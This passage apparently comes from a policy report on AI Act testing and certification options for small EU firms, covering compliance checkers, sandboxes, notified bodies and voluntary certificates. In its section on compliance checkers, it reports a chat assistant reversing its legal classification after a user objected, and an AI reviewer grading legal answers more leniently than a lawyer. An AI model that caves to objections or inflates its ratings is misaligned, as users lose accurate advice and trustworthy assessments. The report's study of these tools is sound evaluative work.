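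Of the six, only COMPL-AI is organised around the text of the AI Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found that it covers most of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, though not the one on logs. One of its scores, for example, measures resistance to cyberattack, which Article 15 requires. However, the score describes a language model, not the product a firm builds on it. A CV-ranking tool and a restaurant's menu assistant that use the same model would get the same score. The recruitment agency that built its own ranking tool could use COMPL-AI to choose between two models, but would still have to test the tool.

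All of these programs can run on the firm's own machines, so the firm can use them for bias tests without breaking the Article 4a ban on sharing sensitive data. The firm loses this advantage if the product itself sends each application to a model on a supplier's servers.

A result from any of the six can go into the technical documentation as evidence on a particular point. None of them creates a presumption of conformity, because none is a harmonised standard that the EU has cited. Their makers also revise them, so a firm should record which version it used. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a change in score comes from the product or the test.

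### Tools that only identify the rules

Another group of tools helps a firm work out which rules apply to it. Most are online questionnaires about what a system does and where the firm will sell it, and they return a risk class and a list of duties. These tools are popular, and Tao and colleagues cite an estimate of 344,000 visits in May 2026 to one site run by a non-profit organisation.

Tao and colleagues searched for these compliance checkers as a software developer might, found 45 and selected 12 that were public, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act. Eight were questionnaires, two were chat assistants, and two, including COMPL-AI, analysed technical material. The researchers then made up six cases, including a provider of CV-screening software, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, and entered each into the eight questionnaires, which gave 48 reports to compare.

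| Subject | Checkers that covered it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | 10 |
| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 |
| Each of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 | 4 or 5 |
| Provider's duties (Article 16) | 6 |
| Deployer's duties (Article 26) | 5 |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | 3 |

The questionnaires give less coverage to the requirements that involve testing. Six of them, including the European Commission's own checker, choose each question according to the previous answer, and none of these six covered Articles 9 to 15. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because a tool built to classify systems doesn't need to go further. But a firm expecting to learn how to test its CV software would get little from such a tool.

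Some checkers also classified systems wrongly. The TÜV Risk Navigator, a questionnaire, treated any "real-time biometric identification" as banned, although the ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public places. A user with a lawful system had to answer inaccurately to continue. Given the same prompt, a chat assistant built on ChatGPT wrongly called a system prohibited when using GPT-4o and correctly called it high-risk when using GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer after the user objected.

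The reports were also often vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedge, a word that marks a statement as possible or conditional. Some hedging is appropriate, since a checker doesn't know all the facts. But of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave the user no instruction to carry out. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

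The study is limited because the researchers ran each case through each questionnaire only once and did not try to establish the correct legal answer for every output. They also picked the tools in September 2025, before the 2026 amendment changed the dates and several definitions. A firm that uses a checker now should first find out when it was last updated.

A chat assistant built to advise small firms on the AI Act did no better overall than ordinary ChatGPT. In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the assistant on OpenAI's GPT-5 by adding instructions, a guidebook, a list of classified examples and human-checked legal updates. They put 100 questions to TESSA and to ordinary ChatGPT, and an experienced AI lawyer reviewed the answers.

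| Lawyer's rating, out of 100 answers | TESSA | Plain ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fully matches the expected answer | 71 | 70 |
| Does not match it at all | 2 | 0 |
| Strong on legal alignment | 53 | 67 |
| Strong on clarity | 99 | 92 |
| Strong on suitability as governance advice | 84 | 76 |
| Strong overall | 59 | 75 |

The expected answers came partly from a guidebook that TESSA's developers had written and that TESSA could consult. This should have favoured TESSA, yet it led by only one answer. Sillberg and colleagues conclude that the added material mainly improved how the advice was presented. A firm with no lawyer may find the ordinary chat assistant's results more useful. Its answers were clear, and the lawyer who assessed them found none completely wrong, though about three in ten were incomplete.

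A preliminary review done with the help of a language model rated 90 of TESSA's answers as full matches, but the lawyer moved 19 of them to a lower class. A small firm that uses one AI system to check another's legal advice is likely to get somewhat lenient ratings too.

Even a perfect checker or adviser would produce no evidence about the firm's product, because it works only from what the user enters. The CV firm would give the same answers and get the same report whether its tool wrongly rejected 10% or 40% of qualified candidates. The report may help the firm explain why it considers the system high-risk, but Tao and colleagues advise users to treat such tools as a first orientation and "not as evidence of compliance".

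### Test facilities, innovation hubs and the service desk

The EU also pays for places where firms can test some products. Its sectoral testing and experimentation facilities are networks of laboratories, hospitals, farms, factories and city sites. The EU and national governments set them up in 2023 with more than €220 million for five years. The four main networks cover health, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. A small maker of X-ray software could ask the health network for help testing its product on hospital images, and a robot maker could try its machine on a real production line.

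None of the four networks specialises in recruitment, credit scoring or exam marking, so the CV firm has no such facility. The facilities therefore help firms with regulated products, which often need a notified body as well, more than they help most providers under Annex III. The facilities' original funding period runs to the end of 2027, just after the duties for Annex III systems begin and before those for regulated products do.

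Prices depend on the service, and small firms can often get a discount within the EU's limits on state aid. A firm therefore needs a quote before it can compare a facility's price with a private laboratory's.

European Digital Innovation Hubs are more widely available. The EU helps to fund more than 150 of these regional centres, which offer training, advice on finance and a chance to try out technology before buying it, often free or at a reduced price. Ahern (2025) recounts in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that in 2020 the Commission initially favoured using the hubs to help firms comply. By 2025 it planned to use them to get more businesses to use AI. A hub may help the hotel choose ranking software, but the firm that makes the software would need to ask whether its local hub has anyone who can test it.

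A small firm can send legal questions to the AI Act Service Desk, which the European Commission runs alongside an online information platform. Ahern describes a service for start-ups and SMEs that takes questions online in every EU language. National authorities must also give small firms training and a channel for questions. These services could settle whether a product is high-risk and therefore whether the firm needs a test plan of this kind. But the desk does not test products, and its replies do not bind a court.

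Ahern discusses these services as alternatives to sandboxes but gives no figures for the firms they served, the prices those firms paid or the tests that resulted, so it is hard to judge how much they add to small firms' testing capacity. Ahern also points out that the schemes overlap and that a small firm can spend considerable time working out which one it needs, and recommends that the EU audit them all and publish a clear guide.

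### What a regulatory sandbox offers

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The idea came from British financial regulation, where the first one opened in 2016. Under the amended Article 57, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, each member state must have at least one AI sandbox operating by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Several states may run one jointly.

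A firm that gets a place agrees a plan with the authority before it starts, covering what it will test, how and for how long. According to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a sandbox may be physical, digital or both, and may include supervised tests in real conditions. The authority advises on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can suspend the tests if it finds a serious risk, and end them if there is no remedy. At the end, it writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons.

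Small firms get priority access to regulatory sandboxes and will probably pay nothing to take part, apart from the cost of their own staff time. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* describes draft common rules under which SMEs take part free of charge, while authorities may recover their costs from larger companies. The Commission had not adopted these rules by April 2026, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service.

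The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. It would cover only the systems the AI Office supervises, which few small firms make.

A sandbox may not give a firm the resources it lacks. Ahern suggests that authorities could offer computing power, test sites and synthetic data, but each country decides whether to do so. Real personal data are harder to provide. The Act relaxes data protection rules in sandboxes only for certain systems that serve a public interest, and a commercial CV tool would probably not qualify. The firm of 20 might therefore leave with a much better test plan but no job applications to use in the tests.

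Article 60 of the Act offers another way to get test data, even for a new firm with no customers. A provider can test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox, alone or with a future customer, at any time before the system goes on the market. The CV firm could ask an employer to let the tool process incoming applications while recruiters shortlist candidates in the usual way, then compare the tool's shortlist with theirs.

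The conditions are strict. The market surveillance authority must approve the plan, the people affected must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to disregard the system's output. The 2026 amendment extended this option to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Each member state decides whether to allow it for machinery, which is now in Section B.

### What the exit report is worth

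Under Article 57(7), market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the exit report "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The report is not a certificate and creates no presumption of conformity, and a notified body can still disagree with it. Ahern reports that Luxembourg's planned sandbox, for example, will offer firms an assurance of compliance but leave formal approval to notified bodies.

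The report's value therefore depends on how the firm must assess its product. A maker of X-ray software can show the report to a notified body and may save some time. The CV firm has no notified body, so the report cannot speed up an outside assessment. But the firm can include it as evidence in its own file, which could help if an authority later asks why the firm considered its tests sufficient.

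Some researchers would give the report more weight, arguing that a presumption of conformity would spare firms from proving the same thing twice. But a sandbox tests a system for a limited time, and customers might take participation as a sign that the product is safe. Critics of financial sandboxes have already raised this concern. The objection is a good one for AI because a firm may change its model soon after leaving the sandbox.

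Participants also get some legal protection. An authority may not fine a firm under the AI Act for a breach during the sandbox if the firm followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. But the law still applies, and the firm remains liable for harm to others. Ahern suggests compulsory insurance, which would protect the people affected but add to a small firm's costs.

The AI Act gives sandbox participants no general exemption from its requirements, so these schemes differ from sandboxes that suspend rules. EU governments have agreed common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, and these principles allow temporary exemptions from legal requirements, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 4 December 2026). The principles do not change the AI Act, and they come from a Commission proposal that Divissenko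 (2026) describes as non-binding in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*.

### Spain's pilot

Spain opened the first AI Act sandbox. It invited applications from late December 2024 to 30 January 2025, received 44, and accepted 12. Testing began on 3 April 2025. Innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the selection score, and the organisers wanted a varied group of high-risk systems.

The twelve projects included a tool that checks job applications against a vacancy's requirements, another that matches freelancers with business projects, and a credit-risk system. Others verified ages, recognised faces, transcribed emergency calls, warned of incidents in crowds and monitored patients by telephone. Ahern lists the projects by purpose, not company size, so the list does not show how many places went to small firms.

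The pilot's clearest result so far is the set of guidelines that AESIA published in December 2025, which Marcelin says the pilot made possible. They include the advice on conformity assessment described earlier. Any firm can read them, including the 32 applicants that Spain turned down, so the sandbox may help far more firms through its publications than through direct participation.

There is much less evidence on whether the pilot helped the participants. Ahern's information dates from June 2025, two months after testing began, and Marcelin gives no test results. Neither source can show whether the pilot made the twelve systems more accurate or helped them pass a conformity assessment sooner.

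### Capacity, coordination and demand

Ahern mainly argues that authorities may lack the capacity to run AI sandboxes, that countries may run them inconsistently, and that firms may not want to join. In June 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were preparing theirs, four had announced plans, and 16 had published no detailed plans (Greece is not counted). The later deadline gives countries more time, but these figures are too old to show how many will meet it.

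Sandbox capacity is limited because supervision takes many hours of skilled work. An authority needs people who understand machine learning, product safety and discrimination law, and must also involve the data protection authority. In finance, the World Bank found that sandboxes used a lot of resources to help a few firms, while simpler advice services could reach many more.

A firm could get different answers about the same product in different countries. One authority might accept a wrongful rejection rate that another would not, and the finished standards might later contradict both. Firms would then have a reason to choose the most lenient sandbox. The common rules are meant to prevent this, and the amended Article 58 requires them to cover governance, supervision and coordination between countries (Future of Life Institute, *Article 58*).

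Firms may also have reasons to avoid sandboxes. They would have to reveal confidential details to an authority that may also deal with their competitors, though Spain promised permanent confidentiality. They might also reveal that their product is far from compliant. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large companies with good lawyers and testers expect to manage without a sandbox. Small firms have more to gain, and Spain's 44 applications suggest some demand.

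Sandboxes will almost certainly have too few places for small firms. If all 27 member states ran a sandbox as large as Spain's, each round would have 324 places. The number of small firms that will provide high-risk systems is uncertain, but if only one in 10,000 of the EU's roughly 26 million SMEs did so, that would be 2,600 firms, or eight for every place. Small firms get priority over large companies, but this helps them little if most of the other applicants are also small.

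The timing is also poor for firms under Annex III. Spain took a little over three months to get from its call for applications to the first tests. An authority that opened its first call on 2 August 2027 and worked at the same pace would start testing in November, only weeks before the duties begin on 2 December. Firms with products under Annex I have until August 2028, so a first round could still help them. The CV firm should plan its tests as though it will not get a place, but apply early if its country opens a sandbox ahead of the deadline.

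## Can notified bodies serve small firms?

A small firm needs a notified body mainly if it makes a biometric system or a regulated product such as medical software. Two examples are the 30-employee maker of X-ray software and a ten-person start-up that sells market researchers a webcam tool for recognising emotions. Each has to find a notified body with the right designation, free capacity and a price the firm can afford.

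### How a company becomes a notified body

An inspection or certification company that wants to assess AI systems applies to the notifying authority in its own country. A country may have its national accreditation body check and monitor these companies, according to *Article 28 Notifying authorities* (2024) on Springlex, a website that reproduces EU laws.

Under Article 31 of the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with a financial interest in the system. It must have enough permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and computing involved, and the Act's requirements. It may bring in outside experts, but its own staff must be able to judge their work. DATUREX's *Recital 126* (2024) also mentions suitable cybersecurity, which matters to a start-up because the notified body may see its model and training data.

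Most companies will use accreditation to prove their competence, but Springlex (2024) shows that a company without an accreditation certificate may submit other documents. The Commission and the other member states then have two months to object, rather than the two weeks they have when a company is accredited.

Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers notified bodies working under Annex VII to be accredited under EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for companies that certify products. The association chose it because Annex VII involves examining the technical documentation as well as auditing the quality management system. The preference is not legally binding. Testing laboratories have a different standard, EN ISO/IEC 17025.

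### What a designation covers

A notified body may assess only the types of AI system in its designation. The 2026 amendment added a list of codes for this purpose, set out in *Annex XIV*.

| Codes | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI under each of the eleven product laws in Section A of Annex I | X-ray software (0111) |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | The webcam tool (0203) |
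| AIH 0101 | Rule-based and expert systems, search and optimisation | A system of hand-written medical rules |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning, by type of data, or learning from the environment | Both firms' image models (0204) |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models | A tool that drafts X-ray reports |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including AI agents | An agent that orders follow-up scans |

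The X-ray firm should look for a body with both the medical device code and the code for image and video. If the firm later adds a language model that drafts the report, the body may also need the code for generative AI. The emotion recognition start-up needs a different combination, which a body that has assessed medical software for twenty years may not hold. There are no codes for recruitment, credit scoring or education, because providers of those systems use internal control.

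The reason notified bodies for medical devices gave most often for refusing applications was that the product fell outside their designation. A small firm can avoid this mistake by checking the official list before it prepares an application. *Article 35* requires the European Commission to publish every notified body's number and the activities for which it is notified.

### When the first bodies can start

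Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in October 2025 that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). After the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk duties, Team-NB said designation could begin only once the EU and the member states had adopted further implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, few if any notified bodies will hold an AI Act designation at the start of 2027.

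Team-NB represents companies that want quick designation, but there is other evidence of delay. The European Commission acknowledged late designations when it proposed the amendment. It also planned guidelines on the competences that bodies need and on the procedure. Germany's implementing law cleared the upper house of parliament only in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV inspection companies.

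The amendment makes the procedure easier for companies already notified under a product law in Section A. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, such a company can make a single application and undergo one assessment for that law and the AI Act, but only where the product law also provides for a single application. A company notified under several product laws applies only once for the AI Act, and the designation covers all of them.

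These companies must apply by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for regulated products begin, but the law sets no deadline for the authority's decision. Meanwhile, the amended Article 43 lets a company notified under a product law assess the AI in those products, if the product-law authority has already checked its independence and competence against four paragraphs of Article 31. The X-ray firm may therefore keep its present notified body even if that body's AI Act designation comes late. The firm should ask whether the authority has made that check, since an old device notification may not have covered knowledge of AI.

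The emotion recognition start-up has no such interim option. Its duties begin on 2 December 2027, and it needs a body designated under the AI Act itself. If applications open in February 2027, an authority will have ten months to designate a company and that company to assess the start-up. Without a certificate, the start-up could not lawfully launch its tool after 2 December, unless finished standards or common specifications allowed self-assessment by then.

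Some biometric providers will have to apply to the Commission for an outside assessment. Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office handles these assessments for systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. In both cases the provider pays the notified body directly. The rule on own models does not cover AI in regulated products. A start-up that builds on another company's model follows the ordinary procedure unless its tool is part of such a platform or search engine.

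### Why a notified body cannot advise its customer

Article 31 bars a notified body, its top managers and its assessors from designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems. It also bars them from any activity that could compromise their judgement, specifically including consultancy. If a notified body chose the X-ray firm's test cases and error thresholds, it would later have to assess its own choices and would have an obvious reason to approve them.

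The rule allows a notified body to describe its procedure, list the documents it expects and explain why a test report is insufficient. The body can also demand a test on images from older scanners if the file contains none. But it cannot write the test plan, decide which scanners matter or draft the missing chapter of the documentation, even under a separate paid contract.

A firm with experienced staff can respond within a week when a notified body finds its evidence of robustness inadequate. The 30-person firm may have nobody who knows what to do next, and would then have to pay a consultant, a university or a testing laboratory as well as the notified body.

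Incomplete files are common even among medical device manufacturers, who have dealt with notified bodies for decades. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission funded, surveyed all 53 device notified bodies. Only 14 of the 52 that certify ordinary medical devices said that more than half of their submissions were complete. "Complete" here means only that no documents were missing, before any assessment of their quality.

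Under Article 34, notified bodies must avoid unnecessary burdens and keep compliance costs low for micro and small enterprises, while remaining as rigorous as the Act requires. They could do this with shorter audits or fewer meetings, but not by supplying expertise the firm lacks.

### Numbers and waiting times in medical devices

Medical devices offer the closest precedent, because the EU replaced its device rules and required notified bodies to obtain new designations. According to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), only 18 bodies were designated in 2020, more than three years after the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017. The number then nearly tripled. Except for the figure of 18, the numbers below come from the Austrian institute's survey. The applications and certificates are running totals for ordinary medical devices and exclude laboratory diagnostics.

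| Date | Notified bodies | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 18 (in 2020) | 1,840 | 224 |
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The gap between applications and certificates is only a rough measure of how many applications are waiting, because one application can lead to several certificates, almost 10,000 of the applications concerned changes to existing certificates, and a few bodies changed how they count. The early rows still show how slowly certification began.

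By 2026 the shortage had eased. Notified bodies had refused 989 of about 31,900 applications, or 3%, and only 30 of the 524 reasons they gave for refusals concerned insufficient resources. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that notified bodies had even reduced their staff as their workload fell. The refusal rate does not count firms that were turned away, or never got a reply, before they could apply.

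Manufacturers estimate longer waits than notified bodies do. The Austrian National Public Health Institute surveyed both groups, including 152 makers of ordinary medical devices, and asked them to estimate the time from signing the contract to receiving certificates for a quality management system and a product.

| Months to the certificates | Share of notified bodies | Share of manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
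| Under 6 | 0% | 6% |
| 6 to 12 | 11% | 18% |
| 13 to 18 | 53% | 21% |
| 19 to 24 | 28% | 21% |
| Over 24 | 8% | 33% |

Each notified body counts once in this table, however many firms it serves, so a few slow bodies with many customers could explain part of the difference. Firms with bad experiences may also have been more likely to answer the survey, which covered only about 4% of all certificates. Small firms may also wait longer, and 57% of these manufacturers had fewer than 50 employees. The published waiting times are not broken down by firm size, so they don't show whether small firms do wait longer.

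The process also starts before the contract is signed. The largest group of manufacturers, 44%, took 6 to 12 months to prepare the application, and 42% said they then waited more than three months for a signed contract. A firm that takes 6 to 12 months to prepare, one to three to get a contract and 13 to 18 to complete the assessment needs 20 to 33 months in total.

### What device certification costs

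The manufacturers' survey also includes data on fees. A medical device certificate can cover the firm's quality management system or, for the riskiest products, the product itself. The table gives the median fee, with the average in brackets.

| Cost | Quality management system | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body's fees for the first certificate | €32,500 (€56,900) | €50,000 (€83,800) |
| Total cost of the first certificate | €50,000 (€88,900) | €100,000 (€194,800) |
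| Notified body's fees in each later year | €22,350 (€29,300) | €20,000 (€26,100) |

Between 41 and 54 manufacturers answered each of these questions. The averages are much higher than the medians because a few certificates were very expensive. Fees for a first product certificate ranged from €1,500 to €455,000. The figures combine small and large firms. They also exclude answers of zero, which may make them somewhat too high.

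If the X-ray firm needs only a certificate for its quality management system, the median fees are €32,500 for the first certificate and €89,400 over the next four years, a total of €121,900, or about €24,400 a year. Because most of the fees come after the first certificate, a small firm that compares only initial quotes could choose a body that costs more overall. An AI assessment would add to these fees, though the body can combine some of the work.

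On average, notified body fees made up about 64% of the total cost of a first quality management certificate and 43% for a product certificate. Reducing these fees for small firms would not lower the other costs, such as the manufacturer's own work and outside help.

Reapproval costs have led some manufacturers to drop products. Of the 152 manufacturers in the survey, 73 had stopped producing or supplying at least one device to the EU market since 2021, and 46 of those said one reason was that the device's revenue did not justify the cost. Some of the devices were also old or sold poorly, so the new rules were not always the only cause.

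The evidence on firm size is mixed. Citeline's *Study* reports a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, on where firms launch new products first. The number choosing the EU had fallen by 33% among large makers of medical devices and by 19% among small and medium-sized ones. This counts against the claim that the rules drove away mainly small firms. It does not show that small firms coped better, because large firms may find it easier to launch elsewhere.

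### What carries over to AI

The X-ray firm can expect a similar process, because the same notified bodies will assess its AI along with the device. If it started from nothing in December 2026, the shortest of the periods above, 20 months, would end in August 2028, just as its AI duties begin. A firm that already has a device certificate and a working quality management system should need less time, but it still has to add the AI evidence, and its notified body still has to learn how to judge that evidence.

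The rush for certificates should be smaller for AI than it was for medical devices. Notified bodies reported about 25,000 valid certificates under the old device rules in April 2022, and manufacturers had to move the products they wanted to keep selling to the new rules. The AI Act lets existing systems stay on the market until their design changes significantly, and most Annex III systems never need a notified body. But notified bodies for devices could draw on decades of practice with medical products, whereas nobody has yet issued a certificate under Annex VII of the AI Act, and most of the standards that would guide an assessor are unfinished.

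Biometric firms also avoid the large expense of a clinical evaluation, which most medical devices need. This evaluation reviews evidence that the product is safe and works for patients. In the manufacturers' survey, its median cost was €20,000 for a lower-to-medium-risk device and €40,000 for most devices in the next class up. The emotion recognition start-up needs test data but no clinical evaluation, so it may face lower fees and shorter waits than medical device makers do.

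But software changes could raise costs. In the manufacturers' survey, 59% of applications concerned changes to existing certificates, even though many of the products were instruments and implants that change slowly. An AI firm that retrains its model every few months without having planned for this in its first application could be dealing with its notified body almost continuously and paying more than it was first quoted.

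### Will medical devices leave the AI Act?

The X-ray firm also has to plan for a possible change in the law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the medical device rules that would, among other things, move devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act's high-risk duties would then no longer apply to them directly, as has already happened with machinery. *Euro Roundup*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, says the pending reform would also make notified bodies' oversight depend more on risk. That could lower the yearly fees for a small firm with a low-risk product.

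Medical devices are still subject to the AI conformity requirements after the 2026 amendment, which left both device regulations in Section A. The new Annex XIV has a code for each regulation. Until the legislature adopts something else, the X-ray firm has to prepare for August 2028.

Manufacturers argue that the device rules already require risk management, a quality management system, evidence of performance and, for most AI software, assessment by a notified body. They say the AI Act makes them prove much the same thing twice, and that a firm of 30 has few people to write the second set of documents.

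The TÜV association objects to the release. Its members include notified bodies, but they would keep their device work either way, so commercial interest explains only part of its position. Recital 64 of the AI Act, which Jacobs and colleagues quote, supports the objection by warning that medical devices containing AI might present AI-specific risks that the product rules do not address. For example, a device assessor might accept good average accuracy in a clinical study without checking whether the training images represented all the patients the product will serve.

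The outcome depends largely on what replaces the AI Act's requirements. If the Commission had to add equivalent requirements to the device rules, as it must for machinery, the X-ray firm would avoid some duplicate paperwork but still have to do most of the testing. If the Commission had no such duty, the firm could have less to test, and patients would depend on how much the firm's notified body chose to ask about the AI.

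## Can a small firm buy the testing it needs?

Laboratories, consultancies and certification companies already sell tests and certificates for AI systems. The CV firm, which uses internal control, may want an outside test because nobody else will check its work before the first sale. The maker of X-ray software may want one because its notified body cannot write the test plan for it. Either firm must supply much of what the test requires, and it normally chooses and pays the people who judge its product.

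### What is for sale

| Product | What the seller examines | What the buyer must supply | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical test of one system | The system's answers to test cases | Access to the system, its intended purpose, error thresholds and usually the data | Measured results |
| Certification of one system | Documents and procedures, sometimes with tests | Technical documentation that is nearly complete | A certificate for that system and use |
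| Certification of a management system | How the firm organises its work on AI | Written procedures, and records showing that staff follow them | A certificate for the organisation |
| Compliance software | Whatever the firm enters or connects | The facts and the test results | An organised file and a list of gaps |

Only the technical test always produces new evidence about how the product behaves. A tester might run 4,500 applications through a CV-screening tool and report how often it wrongly rejects candidates from each group. The firm can put that report straight into its technical documentation.

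Certification compares a system with a list of criteria, and the firm has to do a good deal of work beforehand. TÜV Saarland Solutions' *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), which sets out the requirements for one German seal, requires complete technical documentation of the system's development, workings, risks and planned use. The firm needs this documentation before it is ready to buy the seal. It must also have a written impact assessment that it reviews regularly, and must monitor the system in operation.

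The best-known certificate for a management system follows ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors read the firm's policies, interview staff and sample records to find out whether it assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects mistakes. They normally return every year and repeat the full audit after three years. They may check that the CV firm has a procedure for measuring wrongful rejections and has followed it, but they don't measure the rate themselves. A firm might reasonably buy this certificate because a large customer insists on it. If it only wants to comply with the AI Act, it should start with EN 18286, since the Commission has ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

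Compliance software, sold by subscription, stores policies, collects records from the firm's other programs and matches them to the articles of the law. This can save a twelve-person firm a lot of clerical work. But the software can usually confirm only that a test report exists, not that the test was good. Many of these products now use AI to draft missing documents, so a firm could end up with a well-written description of tests that nobody ran.

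### What a voluntary certificate is worth in law

None of these products creates a presumption of conformity with the requirements on accuracy, data or robustness. Under the original Act, a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme can create that presumption, but only for the cybersecurity requirements.

The provider also remains responsible for a product after it is certified. If the product proves faulty, the provider might try to recover its losses from the tester, but the contract may limit the tester's liability to the price of the test.

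Some certificates nevertheless use the language of the Act. TÜV SÜD (2025) sells voluntary "conformity certificates" to manufacturers that want an independent opinion of their product and documentation before the compulsory procedure. These may cover "some or all" of the technical requirements, so a customer must check the certificate to see which. The opinion could help the X-ray firm find gaps early, but it does not replace the notified body's certificate.

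### The TÜV companies and TRUSTIFAI

The TÜV companies announced a joint AI certification programme on 26 November 2026. According to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, the programme will begin regular operation in 2027. Three organisations took part in the trials: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege. Hesse's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (2026) describes three certificates that a firm can buy separately.

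| Certificate | What the TÜV company examines | Would it suit the CV firm? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety of systems outside the high-risk class | No, because CV screening is high-risk |
| AI Risk Coverage | How the provider limits the risks of a particular use, from documents and site visits | Partly, as a check on its file and procedures |
| AI Assurance | The same, with tests of selected properties such as resistance to unexpected inputs | Yes, if those properties include wrongful rejections and differences between groups |

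The TÜV companies still plan to revise the final criteria using what they learned in the trials, so a firm cannot yet know exactly what it would be buying. In a survey the companies commissioned, 73% of 1,009 people in Germany considered voluntary certification important. To check AI safety, 55% trusted independent testing organisations most, and 6% trusted the manufacturers most. The survey suggests that a certificate could help a small firm win customers, but it is not evidence that the tests find faults.

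Austria already has a certification service, TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture between TÜV Austria and research partners including the Software Competence Center Hagenberg. According to pressetext's *Geprüfte KI-Sicherheit statt Black Box*, a company statement of 3 December 2026, the scheme has 56 test categories covering IT security, model quality, ethics and data protection. TRUSTIFAI says its catalogue already takes account of the AI Act and that its experts help write the European standards. This may keep the catalogue close to the coming rules.

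APA-OTS's *TRUSTIFAI und TÜV AUSTRIA schließen erfolgreiche KI-Inspektion für Global Hydro ab* (2026) describes a completed inspection of an AI system at Global Hydro, a maker of hydropower equipment. The system uses sound picked up by sensors on a turbine's casing to estimate how much sediment has worn the turbine down. TRUSTIFAI examined the system's performance, scope definition and data quality, as well as the company's procedures and human oversight. The system flags uncertain predictions and switches to a fallback mode when inputs are missing or faulty. TRUSTIFAI's checks were sensible, and similar ones would apply to a CV tool. But the announcement reports only that the inspection succeeded and gives no error rates, so an outsider can't tell how demanding it was.

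### Singapore's trial of outside testers

Singapore has published more about what happens when a firm has a specialist test its system. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media and technology regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. Testing took place in March and April, according to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*.

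Each application in the pilot had to be in use or intended for use, and its tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or ran it. Checks of procedures did not count as testing. The tester examined the whole application, because a language model that performs well alone can still fail when connected to a company's data and software.

The 17 applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff and five for outside users. Fifteen summarised text and twelve extracted data from documents. Eight classified things or made recommendations, which is closest to what a CV tool does.

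AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that most participants cared about accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their use, and harmful content. Deciding what to test was difficult. Testers seldom used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in applications for outside users. They mostly used test cases specific to the application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated users.

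No participant had a suitable test data set ready, so people and AI systems had to create realistic, hostile and unusual cases. A specialist hired by the CV firm may therefore not have a store of job applications that have already been judged, and one that recently worked for a hospital probably has none.

Judging the answers was also hard. The testers in the pilot relied mainly on human reviewers and on language models as judges. They needed human experts throughout, but human review alone was too slow for large tests, and AI judges needed careful design and comparison with human verdicts. Testers also often had to look at a system's intermediate steps. If a CV tool first extracts each candidate's work history and then ranks the candidates, a tester who sees only the ranking cannot tell at which step the tool missed a job.

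The effort was modest for so many systems. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* mentions more than 100 participants and "hundreds of hours". If that means 200 to 1,000 hours, each system got 12 to 59 hours on average. Recruiters would need 750 hours just to judge the job applications for the group comparison described earlier. A test as long as those in Singapore could find many faults in a CV tool, but it would be far too short to show whether the tool treats two groups equally, unless the firm supplied data that recruiters had already judged.

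### How a buyer can judge a tester

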